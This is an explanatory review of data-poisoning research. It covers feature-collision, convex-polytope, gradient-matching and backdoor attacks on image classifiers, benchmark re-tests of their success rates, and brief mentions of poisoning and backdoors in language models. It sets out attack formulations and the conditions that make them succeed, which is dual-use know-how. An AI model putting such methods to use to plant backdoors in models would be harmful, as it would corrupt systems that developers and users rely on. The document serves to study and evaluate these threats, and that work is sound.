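# Realism and evaluation standards in data poisoning research

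## What a poisoning experiment contains

Data poisoning means changing or adding to a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. Developers often collect this data from sources they do not control, such as web pages, user uploads and public datasets. An attacker who can add material to one of those sources can influence the model without breaking into the developer's systems. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, traces the first attacks to 2006, against computer-security programs. Attacks that take effect on one chosen input, or on inputs containing a hidden pattern, followed in 2017, mostly against image classifiers.

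Most of what researchers know about how well poisoning works comes from experiments in which the same team acts as both attacker and victim. The team picks the data, makes the poisons, trains the model and counts the successes. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from these counts about an outsider's attack on someone else's model.

### One example: 500 images in 50,000

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of small color photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, birds, dogs and frogs. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker can alter 500 of the training images. Those 500 are the poisons, the other 49,500 are the clean data, and the poison rate (the poisoned fraction of the training set) is 1%.

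In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) run their experiments on this dataset in two stages. In the crafting stage, the attacker picks a target photograph from the test set, such as a parrot, and a wrong label for it, such as "dog". The attacker then alters the pixels of 500 training photographs of dogs by amounts too small for a person to notice. In the evaluation stage, the experimenters put the altered photographs back into the training set, train a new model (the victim) on all 50,000 images, and show it the parrot. The attack succeeds only if the victim labels the parrot "dog"; any other wrong label does not count.

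One such run either succeeds or fails, so experimenters repeat it with other targets and new random starting weights and report the attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of attempts that succeed. They also measure clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary test images, because a victim who noticed a drop would investigate.

The parrot example is a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants one chosen input misclassified and does not alter that input. A backdoor attack uses a trigger, a pattern the attacker adds to some training images and later to any image they want misclassified. In the CIFAR-10 example, the attacker could paste a small patch into the corner of 500 images and label them all "dog". A model trained on them may then classify anything with the patch as a dog. The attacker must be able to alter inputs after the model is in use, but does not have to choose those inputs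 in advance. The ASR of a backdoor is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label, so one trained model can provide thousands of test cases, compared with one for a targeted attack.

Other attackers want the model to perform badly overall, and researchers measure their success by the fall in clean accuracy. Cinà and colleagues call these attacks indiscriminate. They note that the versions aimed at deep neural networks assume control over a large part of the training data, which they consider a very demanding assumption when the data come from many contributors.

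Papers define "data poisoning" differently. Huang and colleagues reserve the term for attacks without a trigger, while Cinà and colleagues follow the more common practice of including backdoors. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) aims to sort out the overlapping terms for models that process text. It also notes that nearly every published attack inserts or replaces data, and that almost nobody has studied an attacker who deletes some.

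### Clean and dirty labels

A training example pairs an image x with its correct label y. Cinà and colleagues write a poison as (x + δ, y′), where δ is the change to the image and y′ is the label the poison carries. The poison is clean-label if y′ = y, meaning a person checking it would accept the label, and dirty-label otherwise. An attacker who changes only labels leaves δ at zero.

The case for studying clean-label poisons assumes that someone inspects the training data. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies luggage. The attacker wants one particular bag to pass as safe and can alter a small part of the training images, but a human observer looks over the whole training set. The observer would notice wrong labels, so the attacker alters images slightly and keeps their labels correct. Without the observer, the attacker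 could simply put the target itself into the training set with the wrong label, as the paper points out. Much of the technical difficulty in this literature therefore comes from assuming that there is an observer.

### The attacker's problem in symbols

Write C for the clean data, P for the poisons and θ for the weights of the model, the numbers that training adjusts. Let z be the target and a the label the attacker wants for it. Two quantities matter. The training loss T(C ∪ P; θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ fits the clean and poisoned data together. The adversarial loss A(z, a; θ) measures how far the same model is from giving z the label a. In the formulation of Huang and colleagues, with the symbols simplified, the attacker's problem is:

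> choose P to minimize A(z, a; θ(P)),
>
> where θ(P) is the θ that minimizes T(C ∪ P; θ).

A clean-label attacker must also keep every pixel of a poison within ε of its original value, a limit called the perturbation bound. Researchers usually state ε on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness, and ε = 8 is a common choice.

The attacker picks the data, the victim trains on it in the ordinary way, and the attacker's score depends on the resulting weights θ, which the attacker never sets directly. This is called bilevel optimization because the victim's training is an optimization nested inside the attacker's. For a backdoor, triggered images replace z, and a second term keeps clean accuracy high. For an indiscriminate attack, the attacker maximizes the model's error on clean images. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats the rest of the field's methods as heuristics for this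 problem.

Nobody solves it exactly for a deep network, though early researchers could solve the inner problem outright for support vector machines and other simple models. To decide whether to brighten a pixel, the attacker would need to trace the effect of that change through every step of training to the final weights. Huang and colleagues put the length of a complete trace in their own CIFAR-10 setting at roughly 100,000 steps. The victim also starts from random weights and sees the images in random order, so a perfect solution for one training run would not be exact for the run the victim carries out.

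Attackers train their own model, called a surrogate, and use it in place of the victim's. Huang and colleagues use 24 surrogates, each at a different point in its training. They simulate two training steps ahead on each, see how the adversarial loss changes, adjust the poisons, and repeat the process 60 times. When a surrogate reaches the end of its training, it starts again from new random weights, which discourages poisons that work against only one network.

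Geiping and colleagues take a shorter route, which they call gradient matching. Each training step moves the weights in a direction computed from the data, called the gradient. They first compute the gradient that the target would produce if it were in the training set with the label "dog". Then they alter the poisons until their combined gradient points the same way, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If this agreement lasts during the victim's training, training on the correctly labeled dog images moves the weights much as training on the mislabeled parrot would have.

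An older method, feature collision, applies when the victim reuses an existing network φ to turn images into lists of features. The attacker chooses δ to minimize the distance between φ(x + δ) and φ(z), so that the poison and the target have similar features even though they look different to a person.

Many attacks involve no optimization. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) classify the patch-and-relabel backdoor as a heuristic attack, which follows a fixed rule and needs little computation but leaves anomalies in the data that a defender might detect.

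### Choices that move the score

Two teams can run the same attack on the same dataset and report very different success rates without either making a mistake. The rates also depend on the threat model, which is the stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and timing, and on decisions about the victim that researchers often treat as background.

Dataset size determines how the number of poisons relates to the poison rate. If the number of poisons stays at 500 while the clean set grows, the rate falls, which should weaken the attack if the rate is what matters. If the rate stays at 1% instead, a larger dataset gives the attacker more poisons. A 1% attack uses 500 poisons on a dataset of 50,000 images but only 25 on a dataset of 2,500, and a paper that reports only the percentage hides this difference.

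The victim's architecture, the layout of its network, matters because poisons tuned on one layout may not work on another. Success tends to be higher when the surrogate and the victim share an architecture, and testing only on a small or dated network may further overstate the attack's success. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. Different optimizers take the weights along different paths, and poisons made for one path can fail on another. In most of their experiments, Huang and colleagues give the victim the same architecture and training settings that they used for crafting. This is a reasonable way to show that an attack can work at all, but it removes an obstacle that an outsider would face.

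Augmentation is the routine practice of randomly flipping, shifting or cropping training images so that the model does not memorize them. It also disturbs the fine pixel patterns that clean-label poisons depend on, so leaving it out helps the attacker. Huang and colleagues omit it by default and test it separately. Geiping and colleagues apply random shifts, crops and flips while crafting the poisons, so that they are more likely to still work after the victim's augmentation.

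An experiment also sets limits on the attacker. The poison budget is how much training data the attacker may control, expressed as a fraction, a count or a cost, and a bigger budget normally makes the attack more successful. Researchers differ widely on what counts as a small budget. Geiping and colleagues usually stay below 1%, whereas Cinà and colleagues, in their table of published attacks, classify anything up to 10% as "small", which on CIFAR-10 would allow 5,000 images. A looser perturbation bound also helps the attacker, up to the point where the poisons stop looking like natural photographs and the clean-label description becomes doubtful. Trigger size involves a similar tradeoff in backdoor attacks, since a large patch is easier for a model to learn but also easier for a person to spot.

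The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the victim's model and training, to black-box, where the attacker does not and must craft the poison on another model, called a surrogate. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) makes a particularly strong white-box assumption, that the attacker knows the training data, the architecture, the training settings and the weights at every step. Geiping and colleagues assume less, with an attacker who knows the architecture but not the starting weights, the order of the images or the augmentation. More knowledge makes attacks more successful. Worst-case assumptions suit the study of defenses, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, choose a white-box attacker to measure the strongest threat a defender could face.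 Cinà and colleagues point out that even "black-box" attackers who rely on a surrogate usually have partial knowledge of the victim's data or model. They add that some attacks need the exact test image in advance, a requirement that earlier papers had not spelled out.

The stage of training at which the poisons arrive also matters. In from-scratch training, the victim starts with random weights, and the way it represents images changes throughout. In transfer learning, the victim takes a pre-trained network, freezes part of it and trains the rest on new data. If the attacker has a copy of the frozen part, feature collision becomes much easier, because the attacker can compute exactly how the victim will represent each image. Language models, as Zhao and colleagues describe, go through several stages of training, and an experiment that ends right after the poisoned stage misses anything the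 later stages might undo. The attacker also has to act first, so a defender can inspect the data and the finished model afterwards. An experiment without such a defender omits that advantage.

The ASR also depends on how researchers measure it. It rises if they count every misclassification as a success, rather than only those with the label the attacker wanted, or if they test on a pair of classes that the model already tends to confuse. Averaging over random targets gives a different figure from testing only the hardest ones. Huang and colleagues took about six hours on a graphics processor to craft 500 poisons, and they still had to train the victim. Because experiments take this long, teams are tempted to run few trials, which means chance can raise or lower the ASR.

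### What the researchers disagree about

Some researchers think that much of this literature overstates the threat. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), which introduced a University of Maryland benchmark, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues argue that reported success often depends on particular and sometimes unrealistic choices of network and training procedure. They think many published methods pose no practical threat, but some of the newer ones deserve concern. Xu and colleagues object to the usual score, an average over random targets, because it mixes easy cases with hard ones and conceals how often an attack would fail on the hard ones. Cinà and colleagues want experiments to assume attackers with less knowledge and less control over the data, and to test attacks on real applications.

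Other researchers worry that common laboratory practices hide how easy a crude attack can be. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) concludes that backdoor attacks "may be easier than previously expected", especially when a model trains on large amounts of untrusted data. The paper acknowledges that it does not demonstrate a complete attack, since it does not show a backdoor surviving realistic later training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, calls the poisoning of web-scale datasets practical. Geiping and colleagues had already called poisoning a credible threat to large-scale systems, though they worked with carefully optimized images rather than crude ones.

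The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they assume different attackers. The skeptics mostly have in mind someone who must hit one particular image, with correct labels and invisible changes, against a model of unknown design. Relaxed training conditions make this attacker look stronger than an outsider would be. But invisible changes and correct labels also handicap the attacker, and they make sense only if somebody inspects the data. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that proper vetting is often infeasible at the scale of modern datasets, and that in many settings getting past automated filters may matter more than fooling the eye. An attacker whose data nobody examines could skip the optimization and add mislabeled or triggered examples. An experiment on clean-label images can therefore overrate the first attacker and underrate the second. Which one a developer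 should worry about depends on who can add to the training data and who checks it.

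## Re-tests of published attacks under standard training

Researchers who propose a new attack usually measure its success rate under conditions they chose themselves. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the original experiments for four well-known attacks on image classifiers as closely as they could, then changed the conditions to be more like those an ordinary developer would use. The attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time in the reproductions. When the victim networks were trained in the ordinary way, three of the four attacks succeeded 12% of the time or less.

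Feature collision and convex polytope are targeted attacks. The clean-label backdoor and the hidden-trigger backdoor use a small patch as a trigger. All four date from 2018 or 2019. The team included Tom Goldstein, who had co-written the papers that introduced feature collision and convex polytope.

### How the attacks work

Feature collision gives the poison nearly the same features φ as the target. For a dog photograph x, a pixel change δ and the parrot z, the attacker's full problem is:

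> choose δ to minimize ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖² + β‖δ‖².

The first term pulls the poison's features toward the parrot's, the second keeps the poison looking like the original dog, and β sets the balance between them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, solve this optimization problem by alternating between a step that moves the features toward the target's and a step that moves the pixels back toward the clean photograph.

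The victim then trains the final layer, which picks a class from the features, on data that includes the poison. The poison is labeled "dog" but sits next to the parrot in feature space, so the boundary between the classes has to move to fit it, and the parrot usually ends up on the dog side too. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that told dogs from fish, with all but the last layer frozen. A single poison rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average, and the attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets. They warn that attacks on transfer learning do not generally succeed 100% of the time. Their final layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could always fit the poison exactly.

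Convex polytope, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, introduced, asks for less. Feature collision requires each poison to match the target in every feature, which can mean thousands of conditions on one image. Zhu and colleagues found that the optimizer often met them by painting visible traces of the target into the poison. Their attack only requires that several poisons surround the target in feature space:

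> choose the δⱼ and the weights cⱼ to minimize ‖φ(z) − Σ cⱼ φ(xⱼ + δⱼ)‖² / ‖φ(z)‖²,
>
> where every cⱼ ≥ 0, the cⱼ add up to 1, and no pixel changes by more than ε.

The sum is a weighted average of the poisons' features, and the set of all such averages is the polytope. The final layer computes a linear score for each class. If the dog score is higher than the parrot score at every poison, it is also higher at every weighted average of them, so the network classifies any target inside the polytope as a dog. The poisons can be far from the target.

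This objective reaches zero as soon as the target touches the edge of the polytope. A small difference between the attacker's network and the victim's can then put the target outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) addresses this by pushing the target toward the polytope's center, and reports success rates about 50% higher than the convex polytope attack's against some victims.

The clean-label backdoor has two steps. The attacker takes images from the class that the trigger should produce, say dogs, and makes each one hard to recognize:

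> choose δ to maximize L(x + δ, y; θ), where no pixel changes by more than ε.

Here L is the loss on that one image of a trained model with weights θ, and y is the correct label. The attacker then adds a small patch to each altered image. A victim model trained on these images still has to learn to label them as dogs. Their ordinary dog features have become unreliable, so the patch is the easiest feature to learn.

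The hidden-trigger backdoor is feature collision with a patched image as the target. Let z̃ be a parrot with the patch on it. The attacker solves:

> choose δ to minimize ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z̃)‖², where no pixel changes by more than ε.

The poison image looks like a dog without a patch, but its features resemble those of a patched parrot. The trigger therefore never appears in the training data. The attacker reveals it only after the model is in use, by adding it to an image of a parrot.

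### The original conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials of each experiment. For each trial, they randomly chose one of ten trained copies of the network, a target, a class to poison and images from that class. With 100 trials, most of the results have a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 3 to 5 percentage points.

The feature-collision baseline used 50 poisons, each overlaid with the target at 30% opacity. The victim was a variant of AlexNet, a small network by current standards, that had already been trained on CIFAR-10 and was then trained for another 20 epochs (passes through the data) on the same images with the poisons among them. The convex-polytope baseline used five poisons against ResNet-18, a deeper and more widely used network, and retrained only its final layer on 500 images. The clean-label backdoor baseline trained a narrow relative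 of ResNet from scratch on all of CIFAR-10, including 500 poisons. The hidden-trigger backdoor baseline retrained the final layer of another AlexNet variant on data that included 800 poisons.

Three of these setups were called transfer learning, but all three retrained the victim network on images it had already been trained on. Developers normally use transfer learning because they have too little data of their own, so they start from a network trained on different data. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the feature collision setup is equivalent to letting an attacker change the training set for only the last few epochs.

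The rebuilt experiments did not disadvantage the attacks. Feature collision scored 92%, whereas Shafahi and colleagues had reported about 60% with 50 poisons when every layer could change. The rebuilt victim model trained for twice as many epochs on the poisoned data, which may account for some of the gap.

### What changed the success rates

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
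|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| With normalization, augmentation and SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Transfer learning on new data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |

Normalization rescales the pixel values in each color channel to a standard range. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual optimizer for image classifiers. The feature-collision and convex-polytope papers used Adam instead, which sets a separate step size for each weight. The second row combines all three changes, so it does not show which one weakened the attacks.

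Other results from Schwarzschild and colleagues help separate the effects of augmentation and SGD. The hidden-trigger baseline already used normalization and SGD, so the fall in its success rate from 69% to 11% must come from augmentation. They also tested the two targeted attacks with normalization, augmentation and Adam, and feature collision succeeded 42% of the time and convex polytope 37%. Switching to SGD cut convex polytope to 12% but raised feature collision to 51%, an increase small enough to be chance. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison, but only the convex-polytope result supports that. Augmentation looks like the more general obstacle.

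The victim models in the original tests were also less accurate than models trained with standard methods. The AlexNet variant in the feature-collision test reached 74% accuracy on clean test images without normalization or augmentation, and 86% with both plus SGD. Augmentation raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 87% to 95%. A developer would make these changes to improve accuracy, even without knowing about poisoning.

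The attacks were sensitive to different changes. The clean-label backdoor kept most of its success against ResNet-18 but lost nearly all of it under ordinary training. Feature collision kept half of its success under ordinary training and almost none against ResNet-18. Convex polytope already used ResNet-18, so its score in that row is its baseline. The paper also varies the dataset size, class pair, perturbation bound, patch size, whether the target appears flipped, and whether the attacker knows the architecture. Several of these changes also lower the scores sharply.

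The last row of the table is harder to interpret than the paper suggests. The networks in this test were trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, and then retrained on CIFAR-10. Three of the attacks scored below their baselines, and the main text reports the result under the heading "Proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable." But every network was a ResNet-18, so for feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor, the architecture changed as well as the data. Compared with the ResNet-18 row, feature collision rose from 4% to 16%, and the hidden-trigger backdoor rose from 18% to 25%, which could be chance. Convex polytope is the cleanest comparison because its architecture stayed the same, and it rose from 88% to 100%. A plausible reason is that features learned from other classes separate dogs from parrots less sharply, so the attacker has less distance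 to cover. The appendix gives the same experiment the heading "Properly Transfer Learned Models Are Vulnerable," which fits these numbers better. The clean-label backdoor's 2% is unsurprising because it was designed for from-scratch training.

Convex polytope's success rate falls sharply under normalization, augmentation and SGD, to 19.09% according to the main text or 12% according to the appendix. The stated design of 100 trials can only produce whole percentages, so 19.09% cannot have come from it. The standard error in the appendix matches 12 successes in 100 trials.

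### Why ordinary training breaks a match in feature space

Three of the four attacks depend on how one particular network maps pixels to features. The poison is a dog photograph with a faint pixel pattern that moves the photograph's features in that network to a chosen point. This is possible because small changes in pixels can produce large changes in features, but the same sensitivity makes the attack fragile.

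Augmentation makes a poison's features harder for the attacker to control. If the victim shifts or flips the poison during training, its pattern no longer lines up with the filters the attacker tuned it against, and its features change. A network trained on shifted and flipped images also tends to react less to fine pixel patterns, so the attacker can move the features less for the same ε. The second effect probably matters more for the feature-space attacks in the 2021 re-tests because, according to the appendix, the team added augmentation to the networks' pre-training.

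Some augmentation does not disrupt poisons. Lazrag (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, enlarged poisoned datasets for autonomous vehicles with a generative adversarial network, a model that produces new examples resembling its training data. The poisoning spread into the new examples and disrupted the decisions of general-purpose classifiers. This is compatible with the results on photographs, since a generator learns to reproduce what is in the data, whereas cropping or flipping an image shifts its contents.

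Retraining the feature layers weakens the attack more than augmentation does. Shafahi and colleagues added one poison to the training data of a network in which every layer could change. Before retraining, the poison and the target overlapped in feature space. Retraining barely moved the boundary in the final layer, but it changed the early layers so that the poison returned to the images of its own class while the target stayed where it was. The attack exploits a flaw in the network's filters, and training on the poison with its correct label repairs that flaw. Shafahi and colleagues describe making the poison and training the network as opposing objectives.

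Poison Frogs partly got around this problem by using 50 poisons made from varied photographs, each with a faint overlay of the target, so that the network had trouble finding features that separated the target from all of them at once. The attack needed the overlay, the variety and the optimization to work. Even then, the victim started from pre-trained weights and trained for only ten epochs at a very low learning rate. A victim trained from scratch starts with random features and may never resemble the network that the attacker used.

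Poisons that are close to the target in one network's feature space may not be close to it in a new architecture because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, two networks represent the same image in different feature spaces. Surrounding the target with poisons leaves more room for error than matching its features, and crafting the poisons on several networks at once helps if the victim's network resembles them. Neither method guarantees that the target will fall inside the region surrounded by the poisons in a network the attacker has never seen.

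### Why gradient matching holds up better

Witches' Brew, the attack by Geiping and colleagues, matches gradients instead of features. Let g be the gradient of the training loss. One step of training changes the weights from θ to θ − αg, where α is the step size. If the step is small, the adversarial loss A changes by approximately:

> −α‖∇A‖‖g‖ cos γ,

where ∇A is the gradient of the adversarial loss and γ is the angle between the two gradients. Whenever γ is less than 90 degrees, this number is negative, so a step that fits the training data also moves the model toward calling the parrot a dog. The attacker therefore minimizes 1 − cos γ, using only the poisons' combined gradient in place of g.

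In this attack, training the victim's model to fit the poisons helps the attacker, whereas in feature collision it hinders them. The attack also doesn't require the early layers to stay fixed, because the gradient covers the weights in every layer.

The weak point is that the attacker can tune the poisons at only one setting of θ, taken from a trained surrogate, while the victim passes through thousands of others. Geiping and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss falls at each step if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough, but they cannot prove that the alignment lasts. When they checked it on a ResNet-18, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training in the poisoned model but turned negative after the first phase in the clean model, which means that normal training pushes the target away from the attacker's label.

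They also compared the objectives, keeping the rest of their method fixed and training victims from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget. On a six-layer network, gradient matching succeeded 86% of the time, the Bullseye Polytope objective 79% and feature collision 53%. On ResNet-18 with a tighter perturbation bound, gradient matching reached 90%, Bullseye Polytope 4% and feature collision 1%. Matching features can therefore work against from-scratch training in a shallow network, so this is also a way that early tests on small models could be misleading. Each rate is based on only ten targets, with eight victims trained for each, but the gap on ResNet-18 is far too large to be due to chance.

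Augmentation can weaken gradient matching. The attack succeeded every time when neither the attacker nor the victim used augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim alone used it. When the attacker also simulated augmentation while making the poisons, the success rate rose to 91.25%. Most of the attack's resistance to augmentation therefore comes from the attacker knowing, or correctly guessing, how the victim will alter the images.

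### The final benchmark

After showing how much the scores changed, Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed one set of conditions for all attacks and added Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew to the comparison. Each poison's perturbation had to stay within ε = 8, and victims trained with SGD, normalization and augmentation. In the CIFAR-10 transfer test, the victim froze a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trained a new final layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisons. In the from-scratch test, the attacker could poison 500 of the 50,000 images. The attacker received a trained ResNet-18, and the from-scratch victims were a ResNet-18 and two other common architectures, MobileNetV2 and VGG11.

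The team repeated both tests with 250 poisons on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images. The victim used the attacker's own frozen network in the white-box columns below and a different network in the black-box columns.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10 transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet transfer, white-box | TinyImageNet transfer, black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
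|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

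When victim models were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, every attack except Witches' Brew had a success rate below 3%. Witches' Brew averaged 26%, with 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. The attacker had crafted the poisons on a ResNet-18, so success fell as the victim model became less similar to it.

Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark and got 45% on ResNet-18, 36% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. The difference from the earlier MobileNetV2 result could be due to chance, since each result comes from only 100 trials. When they crafted poisons on six surrogate models at once, two of each architecture, the VGG11 score rose to 35% without any loss on the other two. Even the 45% on ResNet-18 is half the 90% they got on that network in their own experiments, which allowed twice the perturbation, used different targets and trained for 40 epochs instead of 200.

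Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's exact frozen network, and 8.5% of the time when the victim used a different one. Many developers start from a public network, so the 85% figure is realistic if the developer freezes that network and the attacker guesses which one it is.

Bullseye Polytope's 44% success rate on TinyImageNet does not fit the account of feature matching given above, because the victim was trained from scratch. The result is not clearly better than Witches' Brew's 32%, since with only 25 trials per attack the difference is 11 successes against 8. But 11 in 25 is still well above Bullseye Polytope's rate of about 2% on CIFAR-10.

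The benchmark has several errors or inconsistencies of its own:

- The hidden-trigger backdoor's three from-scratch scores on CIFAR-10 are 0%, 4% and 1%, which average 1.67%, not the 2.67% in the table.
- One appendix table gives lower CIFAR-10 transfer scores than the main table for every attack but Bullseye Polytope. White-box feature collision, for example, is 16% there instead of 22%.
- The project page of Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues lists black-box feature collision on TinyImageNet as 32%, where the paper has 2%. The paper's appendix repeats the 2%, with the error margin the team used for results of fewer than five successes, so the 32% is probably a typing mistake.
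- The same page names VGG11 as the network for the from-scratch TinyImageNet test, and the paper names VGG16.

None of these affects which attacks did well, but the black-box score on the project page is sixteen times too high, which would distort any comparison with a new attack.

### A re-test from 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues posted their study in 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They reused the Maryland benchmark's versions of gradient matching, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, mainly to find out which targets are easy to poison. Their results are also an independent check on the older numbers.

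The transfer learning tests used conditions close to the benchmark's, with a frozen network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and the first 250 images of each CIFAR-10 class. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 50% of the targets that clean models classified most consistently during training and on 95% of those they classified least consistently. Feature collision succeeded on 1% and 28%, respectively. The benchmark's success rates on random targets, 85% for Bullseye Polytope and 22% for feature collision, fall between these rates, so the two studies agree.

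When networks are trained from scratch, gradient matching looks much stronger in Xu and colleagues' tests than in the 2021 benchmark. They attacked the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set, trying all nine wrong labels for each, and succeeded 79% of the time on ResNet-18, compared with 45% in the benchmark. But Xu and colleagues trained for 40 epochs rather than 200, used only airplanes, and do not state how much a pixel could change, so the higher rate does not mean that the attack improved or that networks became weaker. Geiping and colleagues also trained for 40 epochs in their own experiments and had roughly the same success rate.

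Their TinyImageNet results support the odd score in the benchmark. They attacked VGG-16 with only 50 poisons and grouped the targets by how consistently clean models classified them. Bullseye Polytope succeeded between 34% and 75% of the time depending on the group and the label, about as often as gradient matching. On CIFAR-10 with the closely related VGG-13, it almost never worked except on the least consistently classified images. Because the networks are similar, the dataset probably explains the difference. TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class, and the benchmark's VGG16 reached only 59% accuracy on clean test images, which suggests that it had not learned to separate the classes well. That cannot be the full explanation, though, because feature collision and convex polytope scored only 4% and 0% against the same network.

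The finding that feature-space attacks fail against networks trained from scratch therefore applies to deeper networks on CIFAR-10. The evidence does not show that it holds for every dataset.

### Prototypes and threat estimates

Testing the original attacks under the conditions that real developers use is fair because the papers make claims about a threat. Shafahi and colleagues spend much of their paper explaining why the attack weakens when every layer trains, but they also describe an attacker who leaves poisons on the web for a scraper to collect, and they conclude that the attacks are "extremely powerful" in transfer learning. Zhu and colleagues present their paper as a call for attention to a security concern. One could still argue that a first version of an attack is only meant to show that it is possible. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept part of this argument and call the earlier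 works "valuable prototypes."

Low scores in the re-tests don't show that an adapted attack would fail, because most re-tests take a published recipe and change the victim but not the attacker's method. A real attacker could respond to the change. Geiping and colleagues simulated augmentation in their attack and recovered nearly all the success they had lost to it. They also quadrupled their success on VGG11 by adding that architecture to their surrogates. The clean-label backdoor's fall from 86% to 1% shows that this recipe does not survive normalization and augmentation, but it leaves open whether a modified version could.

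Larger datasets do not necessarily protect the victim either. Geiping and colleagues also poisoned ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. By poisoning 0.05% of the images with ε = 8, they succeeded against 80% of their targets on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with augmentation. They tested about ten targets with one victim each, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that targeted poisoning only works in toy settings.

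The success rates reported in 2018 and 2019 are probably poor evidence of how well those attacks work under ordinary training. Someone who ran the original attack code unchanged against a normally trained network would probably fail most of the time. An attacker who knows roughly how the victim trains and uses a newer method has a much better chance, but it is difficult to say how much better while each team picks its own bound, targets and number of epochs. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues still described the field as fragmented and asked for shared datasets, public code and a standard way of reporting results.

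## Benchmark suites and why their scores differ

A benchmark suite is a package of attacks, datasets, networks and training code that lets researchers run every method under the same rules. The Maryland benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues is one of several. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) covers backdoors in image classifiers, with eight attacks and 14 defenses. BackdoorBench also covers backdoors, APBench covers attacks that lower overall accuracy, OpenBackdoor covers text, and BackdoorLLM and PoisonBench cover language models.

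These suites have no common scale. An attack that lowers accuracy has no ASR in the backdoor sense, and an attack on a language model is judged by the text the model generates rather than by its choice among ten classes. Even suites that use the same dataset and poison rate can produce scores that mean different things.

### What the suites hold fixed

Schwarzschild and colleagues fix what the attacker may do to the training data and how the victim trains. They also publish a list of 100 random targets and the images to poison, so that researchers can test every attack on the same cases.

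When Pang and colleagues compare triggers of different sizes, they control for damage to the model by adjusting each attack so that clean accuracy falls by less than 3%. They then average over ten backdoored models and 100 triggered images for each.

A bigger difference is who trains the model. In the Maryland benchmark, the victim trains on data the attacker has altered. In TrojanZoo, the attacker usually trains the network and passes it to a victim, who reuses it. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning a victim's data involves extra constraints, such as getting the poisons past inspection. They also leave out defenses that clean the training data, since a victim who downloads a finished model never handles that data.

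They contrast their suite with TrojAI, a contest with more than 10,000 backdoored models. Its organizers keep the attacks secret and ask entrants to detect which models have a backdoor. A TrojAI score therefore measures how well a detector works, not which attack is stronger.

The table compares seven results on CIFAR-10, all with a 1% poison rate. BadNets is a patch-and-relabel backdoor from 2017.

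| Attack and source | Victim | Limit on the poisons | Training | Attacker's position | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, Schwarzschild and colleagues | ResNet-18 from scratch | ε = 8 | 200 epochs | Has a trained ResNet-18 | 45% |
| Gradient matching, Geiping and colleagues | ResNet-18 from scratch | ε = 16 | 40 epochs | Knows the architecture | 90% |
| Gradient matching, Xu and colleagues | ResNet-18 from scratch | Not stated | 40 epochs | Knows the data, architecture and training scheme | 78.94% |
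| Clean-label backdoor, original conditions, Schwarzschild and colleagues | Narrow ResNet from scratch | ε = 16, 3×3 patch | 100 epochs | Has a different network | 86% |
| Clean-label backdoor, benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues | ResNet-18 from scratch | ε = 8, 5×5 patch | 200 epochs | Has a trained ResNet-18 | 0% |
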